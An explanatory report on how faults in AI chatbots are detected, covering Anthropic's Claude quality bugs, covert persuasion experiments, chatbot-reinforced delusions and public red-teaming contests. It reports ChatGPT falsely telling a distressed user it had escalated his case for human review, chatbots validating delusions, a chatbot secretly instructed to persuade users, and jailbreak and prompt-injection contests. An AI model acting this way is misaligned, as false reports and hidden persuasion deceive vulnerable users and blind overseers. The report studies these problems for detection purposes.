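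Anthropic confirmed a first fault that same day. In a notice copied in IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), it said that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers from 25 to 28 August. The confirmation therefore came four days after the fault began and a day and a half after it ended. Anthropic first confirmed the routing fault that affected Sonnet 4 on 9 September, 35 days after it began. In its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company credited detailed community reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

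Users contributed most clearly in the case of Opus 3. After Anthropic found the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5, it noticed that complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the same bug and corrected that model too.

### Why the tests missed the faults

Anthropic checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and engineers' spot checks, and released them to small groups first. These steps missed the degradation that users were reporting. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may show nothing wrong. The company also did not run its quality tests continuously on the systems that served customers, where the routing fault was.

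Small declines are hard to measure in any case. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a tracker that gives Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, 50 tasks a day. With 50 results, the success rate has to change by about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant, and with 1,400 results, by 2.3 points. If each task took one request, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests could lower the success rate by at most 0.8 points. Detecting that would take roughly

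1,400 × (2.3 / 0.8)² ≈ 11,600 results

or almost eight months of daily testing. Real programming tasks take many requests, which makes a bad one more likely but also gives Claude more chances to recover.

Automated tests might have helped, along with better evaluations. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its results, so somebody had to read them to notice a failure.

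### Why users contradicted one another

During the routing fault, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server, but below 0.0004% of requests through Google's cloud service were misrouted. A programmer using Claude through Google's service could therefore truthfully report that nothing was wrong while a colleague using Claude Code truthfully reported a problem.

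Exposure was also uneven within each service, because once a wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to answer the follow-up messages too. Suppose a thousand people send 50 messages each and 0.8% of the messages, 400 in all, get degraded answers. If the bad answers fall at random, about a third of the users receive at least one, and most of those users will ignore it. If each affected user instead gets 50 bad answers in a row, eight people get only bad answers and the other 992 get none. Those eight are much more likely to complain, but few other users will be able to confirm their reports.

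Each fault also had its own symptoms, and the compiler bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time, so failing to reproduce a problem was weak evidence that the complaint was wrong.

Privacy rules slowed the work further. Anthropic restricts engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects people who discuss their health or their employer's code with Claude, but it also meant that engineers often could not examine the exchange behind a complaint. Users could give engineers access by submitting the conversation with a thumbs-down or a bug report, but a complaint posted on Reddit did not.

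### Claude Code in 2026

A second wave began in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three changes in the software around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long Claude thinks before answering, because long delays had made Claude Code appear frozen. The company's own tests had shown that this slightly reduced intelligence, and it announced the change to users. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change in April. Their complaints showed that the company had misjudged how much the loss mattered to them, though it already knew about the loss itself.

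The second change introduced a bug. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic believes the bug also explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast.

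On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but user complaints led the company to run a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic immediately removed the instruction.

| Fault | Days until first fix or reversal | Days until Anthropic's public account |
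|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers (2025) | 30 | 35 |
| Corrupted output, Opus 4.1 (2025) | 2.4 | 4 |
| Wrong word choices, Haiku 3.5 (2025) | 9 or 10 | 14 or 15 |
| Less thinking by default (2026) | 34 | 0 |
| Deleted reasoning (2026) | 15 | 28 |
| Word limits (2026) | 4 | 7 |

Detection had not clearly become faster, even though Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations after the first wave. Anthropic could at least immediately rule out the systems that had been at fault in 2025. OpenAI's first correction to the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users took only about two days, but almost everyone could see that fault.

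The long wait for an explanation damaged trust, and Fortune (2026) quotes users who felt "gaslit" by the company's responses. Users can notice a real problem but mistake its cause. Some suspected that Claude was secretly thinking less, but Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, explained in reply to one user's detailed analysis that a February change had only hidden the thinking from the screen.

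### False alarms

Users often complain about declining quality even when nobody finds a fault. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, considered the August fault notable because such complaints often prove unfounded.

Chance alone can produce many complaints about declining quality. Suppose a model fails at 10% of tasks and someone gives it 20 tasks a week. That person will see two failures a week on average, but five or more in about 4% of weeks. Among a million such users, about 43,000 would see five or more failures in any given week, even if the model hadn't changed. If one in a hundred of them posted about it, there would be about 430 sincere complaints, and the people who posted them could easily find one another.

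In 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had deteriorated. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, denied it and suggested that people noticed more faults as they used the model more heavily. Then Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared its March and June versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Its accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took these results as proof that the users were right.

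The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), that the study had confused changed behavior with lost ability. The June version failed a coding test because it put formatting marks around its code, and the test ran the whole answer as a program without checking whether the code itself was correct. The numbers in the other test were all prime, and they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" while the June version nearly always answered "not prime". A model would score 100% on such a test by always answering "prime" and zero by never doing so, whether or not it could recognize a prime.

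The objection is stronger for the code than for the primes. When Chen and colleagues added numbers that were not prime, accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. They attributed this partly to the June version being less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step, which is also a change in behavior. But changed behavior was a fault for anyone whose software relied on the old answers, regardless of what the model could still do.

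Failing to find a fault does not prove that complaints were baseless. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported on 31 October that OpenAI's team had found no single large fault behind complaints about Codex, its programming tool, only smaller issues and gradual shifts in behavior. But *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by the user johnzfitch, describes a fault that had shipped on 1 October. The user reported it on 8 January 2026, with its cause and a way to reproduce it. This fault may explain few of the original complaints, but it was present throughout the investigation. Anthropic's engineers also could not reproduce the Claude Code problems at first. If they had stopped looking in March, people might now regard those complaints as another false alarm.

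### What the number of complaints can tell an engineer

A simple calculation shows why Anthropic could overlook a fault for weeks and then see complaints jump. Suppose 1% of ordinary conversations and 5% of degraded ones lead to a complaint. These rates are invented, but the shares of conversations affected are those of the routing fault.

| Share of conversations degraded | Complaints per million conversations | Increase |
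|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | |
| 0.8% | 10,320 | 3% |
| 16% | 16,400 | 64% |

A holiday or a popular post could easily increase complaints by 3%, while a 64% increase would be hard to miss. A surge in complaints is therefore a good reason to investigate, but there may still be a problem when the number of complaints is normal.

The total number of complaints also lags behind events. On 14 April, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints about Claude. By Anthropic's dates, the company had already corrected two of the three Claude Code faults and had not yet introduced the third, so an engineer who looked only at that day's changes would have found none of them. Some users may not have installed the correction, and others were presumably describing the previous month.

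Grouping complaints by server, model and software version reveals much more than counting the total. In the example with 0.8% of conversations degraded, the faulty servers would handle 8,000 conversations and generate 400 complaints instead of the usual 80. Grouping them by server requires a record of which server handled each conversation, and complaints that identify the conversation. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a reply asks the user to reproduce the problem in a new chat and send its session ID.

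Companies can also compare complaint rates in an A/B test, where news coverage and bad luck affect both groups about equally. At the rates assumed here, the test would need about 1.5 million conversations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.8% fault, which is feasible for a large developer. But if users cannot tell that their answers have become worse, the two groups will complain equally often.

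## Harms that the people affected did not notice

The faults that users caught in GPT-4o and Claude had visible symptoms, such as gushing praise or code that no longer worked. Other harms have no symptoms that the person affected can see. In the formula for expected reports, the chance of noticing (*d*) is then close to zero, so adding users produces almost no more reports. The evidence on such harms comes from two experiments on hidden persuasion and from cases of people whose chatbots reinforced their delusions.

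### A secret experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team posted AI-written arguments there, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The team posted more than 1,700 comments on the forum, which had over 3.8 million members, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Some comments were written in the voice of invented people, including a sexual assault survivor and a domestic violence counselor.

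PC Gamer reports that the researchers found these comments three to six times more persuasive than human comments. The invented identities may explain part of that advantage, since readers reasonably give weight to a survivor's account of assault.

Nobody on the forum uncovered the experiment, even if some members suspected the accounts. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the moderators announced it on 26 April 2025, quoting a description that the researchers had supplied. 404 Media quotes a statement from Reddit that neither the moderators nor the company had known about the work beforehand. Members had little evidence to work from, because the researchers posted 1,700 comments over four months, or about 14 a day, and divided them among 34 accounts.

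Reddit's automated spam filters did better than its readers. They eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts (62%), a penalty that hides an account's comments without telling its owner. But the bans apparently did not lead anyone to ask what the accounts were for. A filter can catch most fake accounts without revealing the harm they are doing.

Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. The central objection was that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent. The team had read each comment before posting it to screen out harmful content, but this did not address the lack of consent or the false identities. The moderators had helped more than a dozen other research teams, and they cited OpenAI's use of an offline archive of the forum as an acceptable way to test persuasion. But an offline test cannot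 show whether people notice that they are arguing with a machine, so the ethical objection also explains why there is so little ground truth on the subject.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A later experiment obtained consent and measured what people noticed. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study.

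| Outcome | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Higher rating of the chatbot as "trying to persuade" (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Higher rating of the chatbot as biased (standard deviations) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

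Users only barely noticed the hidden persuasion. On a five-point scale, their average rating of whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them rose by 0.13 points. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random user of the biased chatbot would give a higher rating than a random user of the normal one about 54% of the time. The figure would be 50% if users noticed nothing, and it is about 86% for the open conversation.

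No single rating would therefore have given the chatbot away, though a comparison of many ratings did. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.128 standard deviations, the unrounded figure, researchers need about

2 × (2.8 / 0.128)² ≈ 960 people in each group

A company with millions of users can do this easily. But the comparison also requires a group with an unmodified chatbot, which only the operator can arrange, and the operator would be the one doing the persuading. Unlike ordinary users, the participants were also warned that the study might include persuasive information and asked directly about bias.

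A company would not have detected the bias from usage figures either. Participants who used the biased chatbot trusted it about as much as other participants trusted theirs and sent about as many messages. They were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations, so a company might eventually lose some customers without learning why.

The small shift in attitudes matters as much as the low rate of noticing, because it shows that unnoticed behavior doesn't always do much harm. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, usually briefly, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues argue that a company wanting a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, which users would be more likely to notice.

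That is reassuring about chatbots that have to bring up a subject themselves, but less so when the subject is already under discussion. In a side experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to present social media favorably and paid participants to discuss social media with it. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as in the main experiment, and most of the shift lasted three weeks. People on r/changemyview had also come to argue about the topic on which the AI was trying to change their minds. Participants in the eight-week experiment were apparently protected mainly because they seldom gave the chatbot a chance to promote its view, rather than because they recognized what it was doing.

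Auditors are better placed than users to detect this kind of manipulation because they can compare hundreds of answers, while a user sees only one. A chatbot can only persuade through what it writes, so Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors send it the same prompts repeatedly and check whether the answers become more political.

### Allan Brooks's report

Some people enjoy a harmful conversation so much that they write to the company about it. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe these emails as one of the first signs that something was wrong. The senders thought they were describing a success, and only other people who read the emails suspected a problem.

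ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. It urged him to warn the National Security Agency. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, reports this in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), based on more than a million words of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT from May 2025. Brooks did eventually realize that his discovery was not real, after roughly three weeks and with help from Gemini, Google's chatbot (Fortune, 2025).

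Asking a second chatbot was a sensible test, and it worked partly because Brooks's belief was about mathematics. Facts can also contradict other kinds of delusion. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* begins with Micky Small, a ChatGPT user who went to a beach for a sunset date with a fellow writer who never came. But someone who believes their chatbot is conscious, for instance, has no such test.

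Brooks then tried to report what had happened, first by telling ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for review, and a few hours later it said the case was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". Both statements were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation.

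A false confirmation is worse for detection than a refusal, because a user who believes the report went through has no reason to send it again. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died that April and had believed he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT.

Brooks contacted OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological harm, and offered his full transcripts. After some automated messages, support explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When he objected, support gave him general advice about chatbots' mistakes and suggested pressing thumbs-down on bad answers. He wrote a third time and attached files of excerpts, but saw no sign that anyone with the power to fix the model had read them. Adler sympathizes with support staff, who handle an enormous number of questions and mostly lack training for people in crisis. But few users will send a report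 this detailed, so a team that could not recognize it would probably miss most others.

### What software could have seen

OpenAI already had software that could detect much of what ChatGPT was doing to Brooks. Adler ran the company's classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages. They flagged more than 85% for unwavering agreement with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. Adler told Fortune that this signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

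It is unclear whether OpenAI was running these classifiers on ordinary conversations when Brooks was using ChatGPT, so the company may have received no alerts about his conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that its investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. Adler's results therefore show that central detection was possible, but they do not show that OpenAI detected the problem and did nothing.

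They also leave out how often the same classifiers would flag harmless conversations, which is the main difficulty at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 799 million users:

| | People flagged |
|---|---|
| Correctly | 504,000 |
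| Wrongly | about 8 million |
| Share of flags that are correct | 6% |

If each reviewer could check 500 people a week, OpenAI would need about 17,000 reviewers to review one week's flags. Flagging only patterns that last for weeks would remove many of the false alarms. Brooks's conversations would easily have met that requirement, but only after he had spent weeks in the delusion.

The real review team is much smaller. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must review millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. OpenAI has said that a small team reviews conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others, and that this team can ban their accounts. Brooks had not threatened anyone, so that process would not have helped him.

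OpenAI has since had AI models review millions of conversations in several languages. It reports that the models found problems that users had described, problems that showed only in a subtle change of tone, and some that users apparently could not perceive. User reports cannot reveal this last group, which is also the hardest to verify because the user cannot confirm that anything went wrong.

A company that treats daily use of its chatbot as a sign of success can count people who are doing badly among its most satisfied users. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

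Newer models respond better to people in distress. Psychiatrists who tested GPT-5 in October 2025 found that its advice was much better, but that it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. OpenAI later began giving its models summaries of safety-related context. It reported that these summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. This makes harmful answers less likely, even in conversations that nobody else learns about.

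### What relatives and doctors noticed

Relatives can see things that a developer cannot, such as that someone has stopped sleeping, but they often can't see the conversation. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation first published in The Observer, describes Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker from the west of England. In spring 2025 he was talking for hours at a time to Grok, xAI's chatbot, and came to believe that it was alive. He stopped sleeping and talked erratically.

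His family realized something was seriously wrong. They called paramedics and took him to doctors and several emergency departments, which sent him home each time. But they did not suspect the chatbot, and they encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. After he entered a psychiatric hospital, the staff let him have his devices, and he kept talking to Grok. His doctors took months to connect his condition to the chatbot.

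Jim had suspected the chatbot before any of them, so *d* was not zero in his case. But he could not explain his suspicion in a way that others understood, because his illness, which might have been worth reporting, had also damaged his ability to report it.

The parents of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, noticed her anxiety and poor sleep in the fall of 2024 and thought her job search was the cause. She told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her parents, her therapist or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Before she died, nobody could connect the symptoms her family had seen, which were only some of them, with what she had told the chatbot.

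Alerts could tell relatives about harmful conversations. OpenAI has introduced them for parents whose children tell ChatGPT that they plan to harm themselves, but they have not worked reliably. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found failures in October 2026. Alerts also raise a privacy problem for adults, some of whom confide in a chatbot because it will not tell their families.

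Jim came to understand what had happened to him by learning about other patients. Months after his recovery, he found an article about Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old Canadian who was setting up The Human Line, a support group for people who had experienced delusions after long conversations with chatbots. Brisson told Jim he knew of hundreds of similar cases. Jim's mental health worker then confirmed that his experience fitted the pattern.

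Volunteers pooled reports and found a connection that Jim's own doctors had missed. The group has collected 376 self-reported cases of psychiatric emergencies, which together involve all the leading chatbots. These cases cannot show how common the problem is, because people have to recognize what happened and find the group before they can be counted. They also do not prove that a chatbot caused any particular illness. OpenAI's figure of 560,000 covers many more people, but some of them would have been ill anyway, and even members of the company's own council on well-being do not know how OpenAI arrived at it.

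Public posts can reveal a change in how people use a chatbot even when the people writing them are not complaining. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of r/ChatGPT showing that posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Someone monitoring the forum could have seen the increase almost as it happened, about ten months before the puzzling emails reached Altman. They would have known where to look for harm, but not whether any had occurred.

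Testers can also look for this behavior without waiting for someone to be harmed. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, gave five chatbots a simulated user who became steadily more delusional. Pulitzer Center reports that Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro consistently validated the delusions and sometimes added to them, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently safe and became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing. Google objected that it had not seen the conversations and could not fully assess the findings. Nicholls thinks a later version of Gemini is safer. Simulated users let testers repeat the same long conversation with every new model, which would be neither feasible nor ethical with real patients. But Nicholls ran these tests in 2026, after patients and journalists had been describing such conversations for months.

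## Volunteers and paid outsiders who test AI models

Luke Nicholls went looking for chatbots that encourage delusions, using a simulated user designed to draw the behavior out, and found several. Most people come across faults by chance while using a model for something else. In the formula for expected reports, someone who searches can raise *p* by choosing conversations in which a fault is likely, and *d* by knowing what the fault would look like. But searchers find only the faults they look for, and at organized events the rules and prizes largely determine what they look for.

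### Ordinary users as auditors

Twitter used to crop photographs automatically to fit its feed. A user posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and the software cut the colleague out. Other users then tried their own pictures and posted evidence for and against racial bias. Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it, but people used it in ways the company had not anticipated. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects such cases. It also cites a company that spent months removing gender and racial bias from its image-captioning software, then learned after release that it labeled mosques and synagogues as churches.

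These cases show that users can find faults that experts miss, but not how often, because most of them are well-known successes. In at least five, including the Twitter cropping case, a researcher rather than an ordinary user noticed the problem first or built the tool for finding it. The public often contributed mainly by checking whether the pattern was real.

DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, studied a more varied group. They recruited 23 people, practiced with each of them on Google Images, and asked them to keep a two-week diary of potentially harmful behavior by any online system. The 22 who took part in the diary study submitted 160 reports, 86 from deliberate searching and 74 from everyday use. The everyday reports average about one per person every four days, a much higher rate than a chatbot company could expect from its users. The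 participants had just practiced for an hour, and the researchers paid them $5 per report for up to six reports.

Of the 160 reports, 77 (48%) described something as both harmful and caused by an algorithm. This share doesn't quite measure precision, because the researchers encouraged people to submit doubtful cases and had no ground truth to check the reports against.

Participants noticed things that the researchers had overlooked. The researchers chose image results for "wedding" because the results left out some kinds of couples and ceremonies, and many participants pointed out that they also left out disabled people.

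*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that makes it easier to search for problems. A user rates a few online comments, and the tool predicts how that person would rate thousands more. It then highlights topics on which the user and a piece of moderation software disagree. Seventeen people without technical training used it to find problems that formal audits had already identified, and some that had received little attention. For instance, the software missed veiled hate and wrongly flagged slurs that marginalized groups have reclaimed.

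Users can disagree about what is harmful. A reclaimed slur, for example, can insult one reader and not another. In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) showed 2,179 people image results that earlier research had identified as biased, along with neutral ones. People of marginalized genders or sexual orientations tended to rate the biased results as more harmful, as did people who had experienced more discrimination. Belonging to a marginalized race made no significant difference. Neither did skill with technology, which suggests that programmers have no special advantage in judging this kind of harm. Because participants were shown the examples, the experiment doesn't show who would have noticed the bias unprompted.

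### The 2023 DEF CON event

When users investigate a system on their own, they may have no consistent goal, as *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes. Public red-teaming events give them one. The best-known took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, where 2,244 people spent two and a half days trying to make eight language models fail at 21 set tasks. The organizers' initial data, in *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of these as successes and graders accepted 2,702, or 42%. (The organizers give 45%, possibly because they left out submissions that nobody had graded yet.)

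ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives success rates from the event's transparency report, published the following year:

| What participants tried to get | Submissions judged successful | Conversations on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 76% | 1,668 |
| Invented geography | 61% | 1,069 |
| A hidden credit card number or administrator access | Over 50% | 3,728 |
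| False statements about the law | 45% | 435 |
| Unequal treatment from overcorrecting for bias | 40% | 191 |
| A claim that some group of people is less valuable | 24% | 773 |
| Excuses for human rights violations | 20% | 529 |

Participants submitted only the conversations they thought had succeeded, so the 76% is closer to the precision of their reports than to the models' error rate in arithmetic. Precision was probably highest for arithmetic because anyone can check a sum, whereas whether an answer excuses forced labor is a matter of judgment.

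Participants in the event did best by asking ordinary questions that contained a false assumption. When one of them asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy, a model described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore, though Qatar is not a significant producer. A well-known hacking trick, by contrast, failed in all 580 attempts. According to the transparency report's summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), innocent users may unknowingly lead a model to tell them what they want to hear.

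Grading took a lot of work. At a rehearsal at Howard University, the organizers needed about one grader for every five participants, according to the *Generative Red Team Recap* by AI Village, the volunteer group that hosted the event. One organizer lacked the cultural background to grade several submissions. Recruiting diverse participants therefore doesn't help much if the graders all have similar backgrounds.

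It is unclear what the companies fixed afterward. They took part on condition that the models stayed anonymous and that disclosure was delayed six months. The released conversations do not identify which company's model wrote each answer, so outsiders cannot use them to check whether a particular company fixed its model.

### How bounties changed what people looked for

A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw. At DEF CON in 2024, organizers offered bounties for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They asked for more evidence than the year before, requiring participants to show that OLMo systematically failed to match its documentation, which the organizers had deliberately filled with claims too ambitious for the model to meet. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explains that single examples of bad behavior can show where to look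 but don't properly measure a model's performance.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. A panel from the institute and its partners sent most submissions back at the first stage of review, usually because they showed only one instance of a known kind of failure. To keep people interested, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, to collect $50 each. By the end of the first day, the panel had stopped paying for single jailbreaks.

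One security engineer complained about both decisions but learned to write more systematic reports. He won $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments, so the small bounties did some good despite the many jailbreaks.

According to its documentation, OLMo supported all common uses, but most participants attacked its safeguards against harmful content. A policy researcher instead noticed that the documentation seemed to allow legal advice, and showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes made things up. The institute changed the documentation to rule this use out. This is one of the few reports from these events that clearly led to a documented change, though the change helps only people who read the documentation.

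The reports also led the panel to discover that it had mistakenly connected a safety filter to OLMo more permissively than expected. Because the organizers recorded every prompt and answer, their spot checks caught several participants whose claims did not match their data. An AI company that received the same claims as screenshots would have had much more trouble spotting these mismatches.

Bounties pay for each success, while forest monitors in Peru received the same monthly payment whatever they found. Paying per success gives people a reason to search hard, but also to repeat whatever worked last time.

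### Cultural bias and data leaks in Asia

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, used red-teaming for a narrower question. In late 2024 it asked participants to find cultural stereotypes in four language models, in English and in regional languages, while writing as ordinary users would. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) covers two rounds, which together come closest to a comparison between experts and a wider group:

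| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology | 308 |
| Countries | 9 | 7 |
| Time available | Half a day | 12 days |
| Submissions | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Accepted by trained graders | 1,335 (60%) | 1,887 (61%) |
| Accepted per participant | 25 | 6 |

The experts' submissions were no more likely to be accepted than those of online participants, but each expert produced about four times as many successes in far less time. Expertise may explain only part of that gap. The experts had traveled to Singapore to take part and had helped define the biases they were looking for, while online participants could log in once and never return. IMDA did not design the two rounds as an experiment, and it advises treating its findings as indicative.

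The experts needed only one prompt for 86% of their successes, often a flattering one such as a request to name the South Korean province with the prettiest people. Regional languages accounted for 69% of the successes, which suggests weaker safeguards outside English, though IMDA acknowledges that participants' language skills also influenced this figure. A fair comparison of the languages would require knowing how many prompts people tried in each.

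The 2026 challenge instead tested whether AI applications leak data they are supposed to protect. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that more than 80 people from 14 countries took part. In one case, extracting the data from an application took over an hour and 58 techniques in English, but no time at all in Khmer. A central tester who worked only in English would have greatly overestimated the protection that Khmer speakers get. One case cannot show how large the gap usually is, but Darshini Ramiah of IMDA also warns in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that safeguards "that appear robust in English can quietly fail" when users switch languages.

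### Large prize competitions

Gray Swan, a company that runs online red-teaming contests, attracts people who search for faults more intensively. In March and April 2025, it held a month-long competition with the UK AI Security Institute to test AI agents, models that can take actions such as sending messages or making payments. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, of which 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Prizes totaled $171,800, less than $3 per success. A related paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), describes the platform's participants as a global community of security researchers.

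A later competition tested whether agents would obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people held 271,588 chats with 13 models and made 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded.

The successes probably far outnumber the separate flaws. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so a version with one changed word counted as new. The main rounds covered 13 models and at most 37 target behaviors, or at most 481 combinations, so each combination had an average of at least 18 successes. A developer would want to know how many distinct weaknesses those successes exploited.

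The 464 people averaged 19 successes each, but a few very productive participants can raise an average. The top three finishers at DEF CON in 2023 had 58 accepted submissions between them, about 16 times as many per person as the average. Graders accepted 81% of what these three submitted, compared with 42% overall. In another contest, described in HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, 217 of the 504 people who registered were active. Almost all the active teams finished the introductory task, but 34% finished the last one.

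Having a few people do most of the testing is not necessarily bad, because one skilled person is enough to reveal a flaw. But it makes the number of registered testers a poor guide to how thoroughly a model was tested, and losing a few of the most active testers could matter more than losing hundreds of others.

### Why successful attacks do not measure ordinary harm

Contestants choose prompts that they expect to work, so a 3.4% success rate does not mean that models misbehave in 3.4% of conversations. The failure rate in ordinary use is the sum of *s* · *q* over all kinds of conversation, where *s* is the share of conversations of a given kind and *q* is the chance that the model fails in one of them. A contest provides some information about *q* and almost none about *s*.

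In this example, the 3.4% comes from Gray Swan's competition and the other figures are invented:

| Kind of conversation | Share of ordinary use | Chance of failure | Failures per billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | 1 in 100,000 | 3.4% | 340 |
| Question with a false assumption | 1 in 100 | 5% | 500,000 |

The dull fault produces about 1,500 times as many bad answers as the dramatic one. A developer that prioritized repairs by the number of prize-winning attacks could easily fix the faults in the wrong order.

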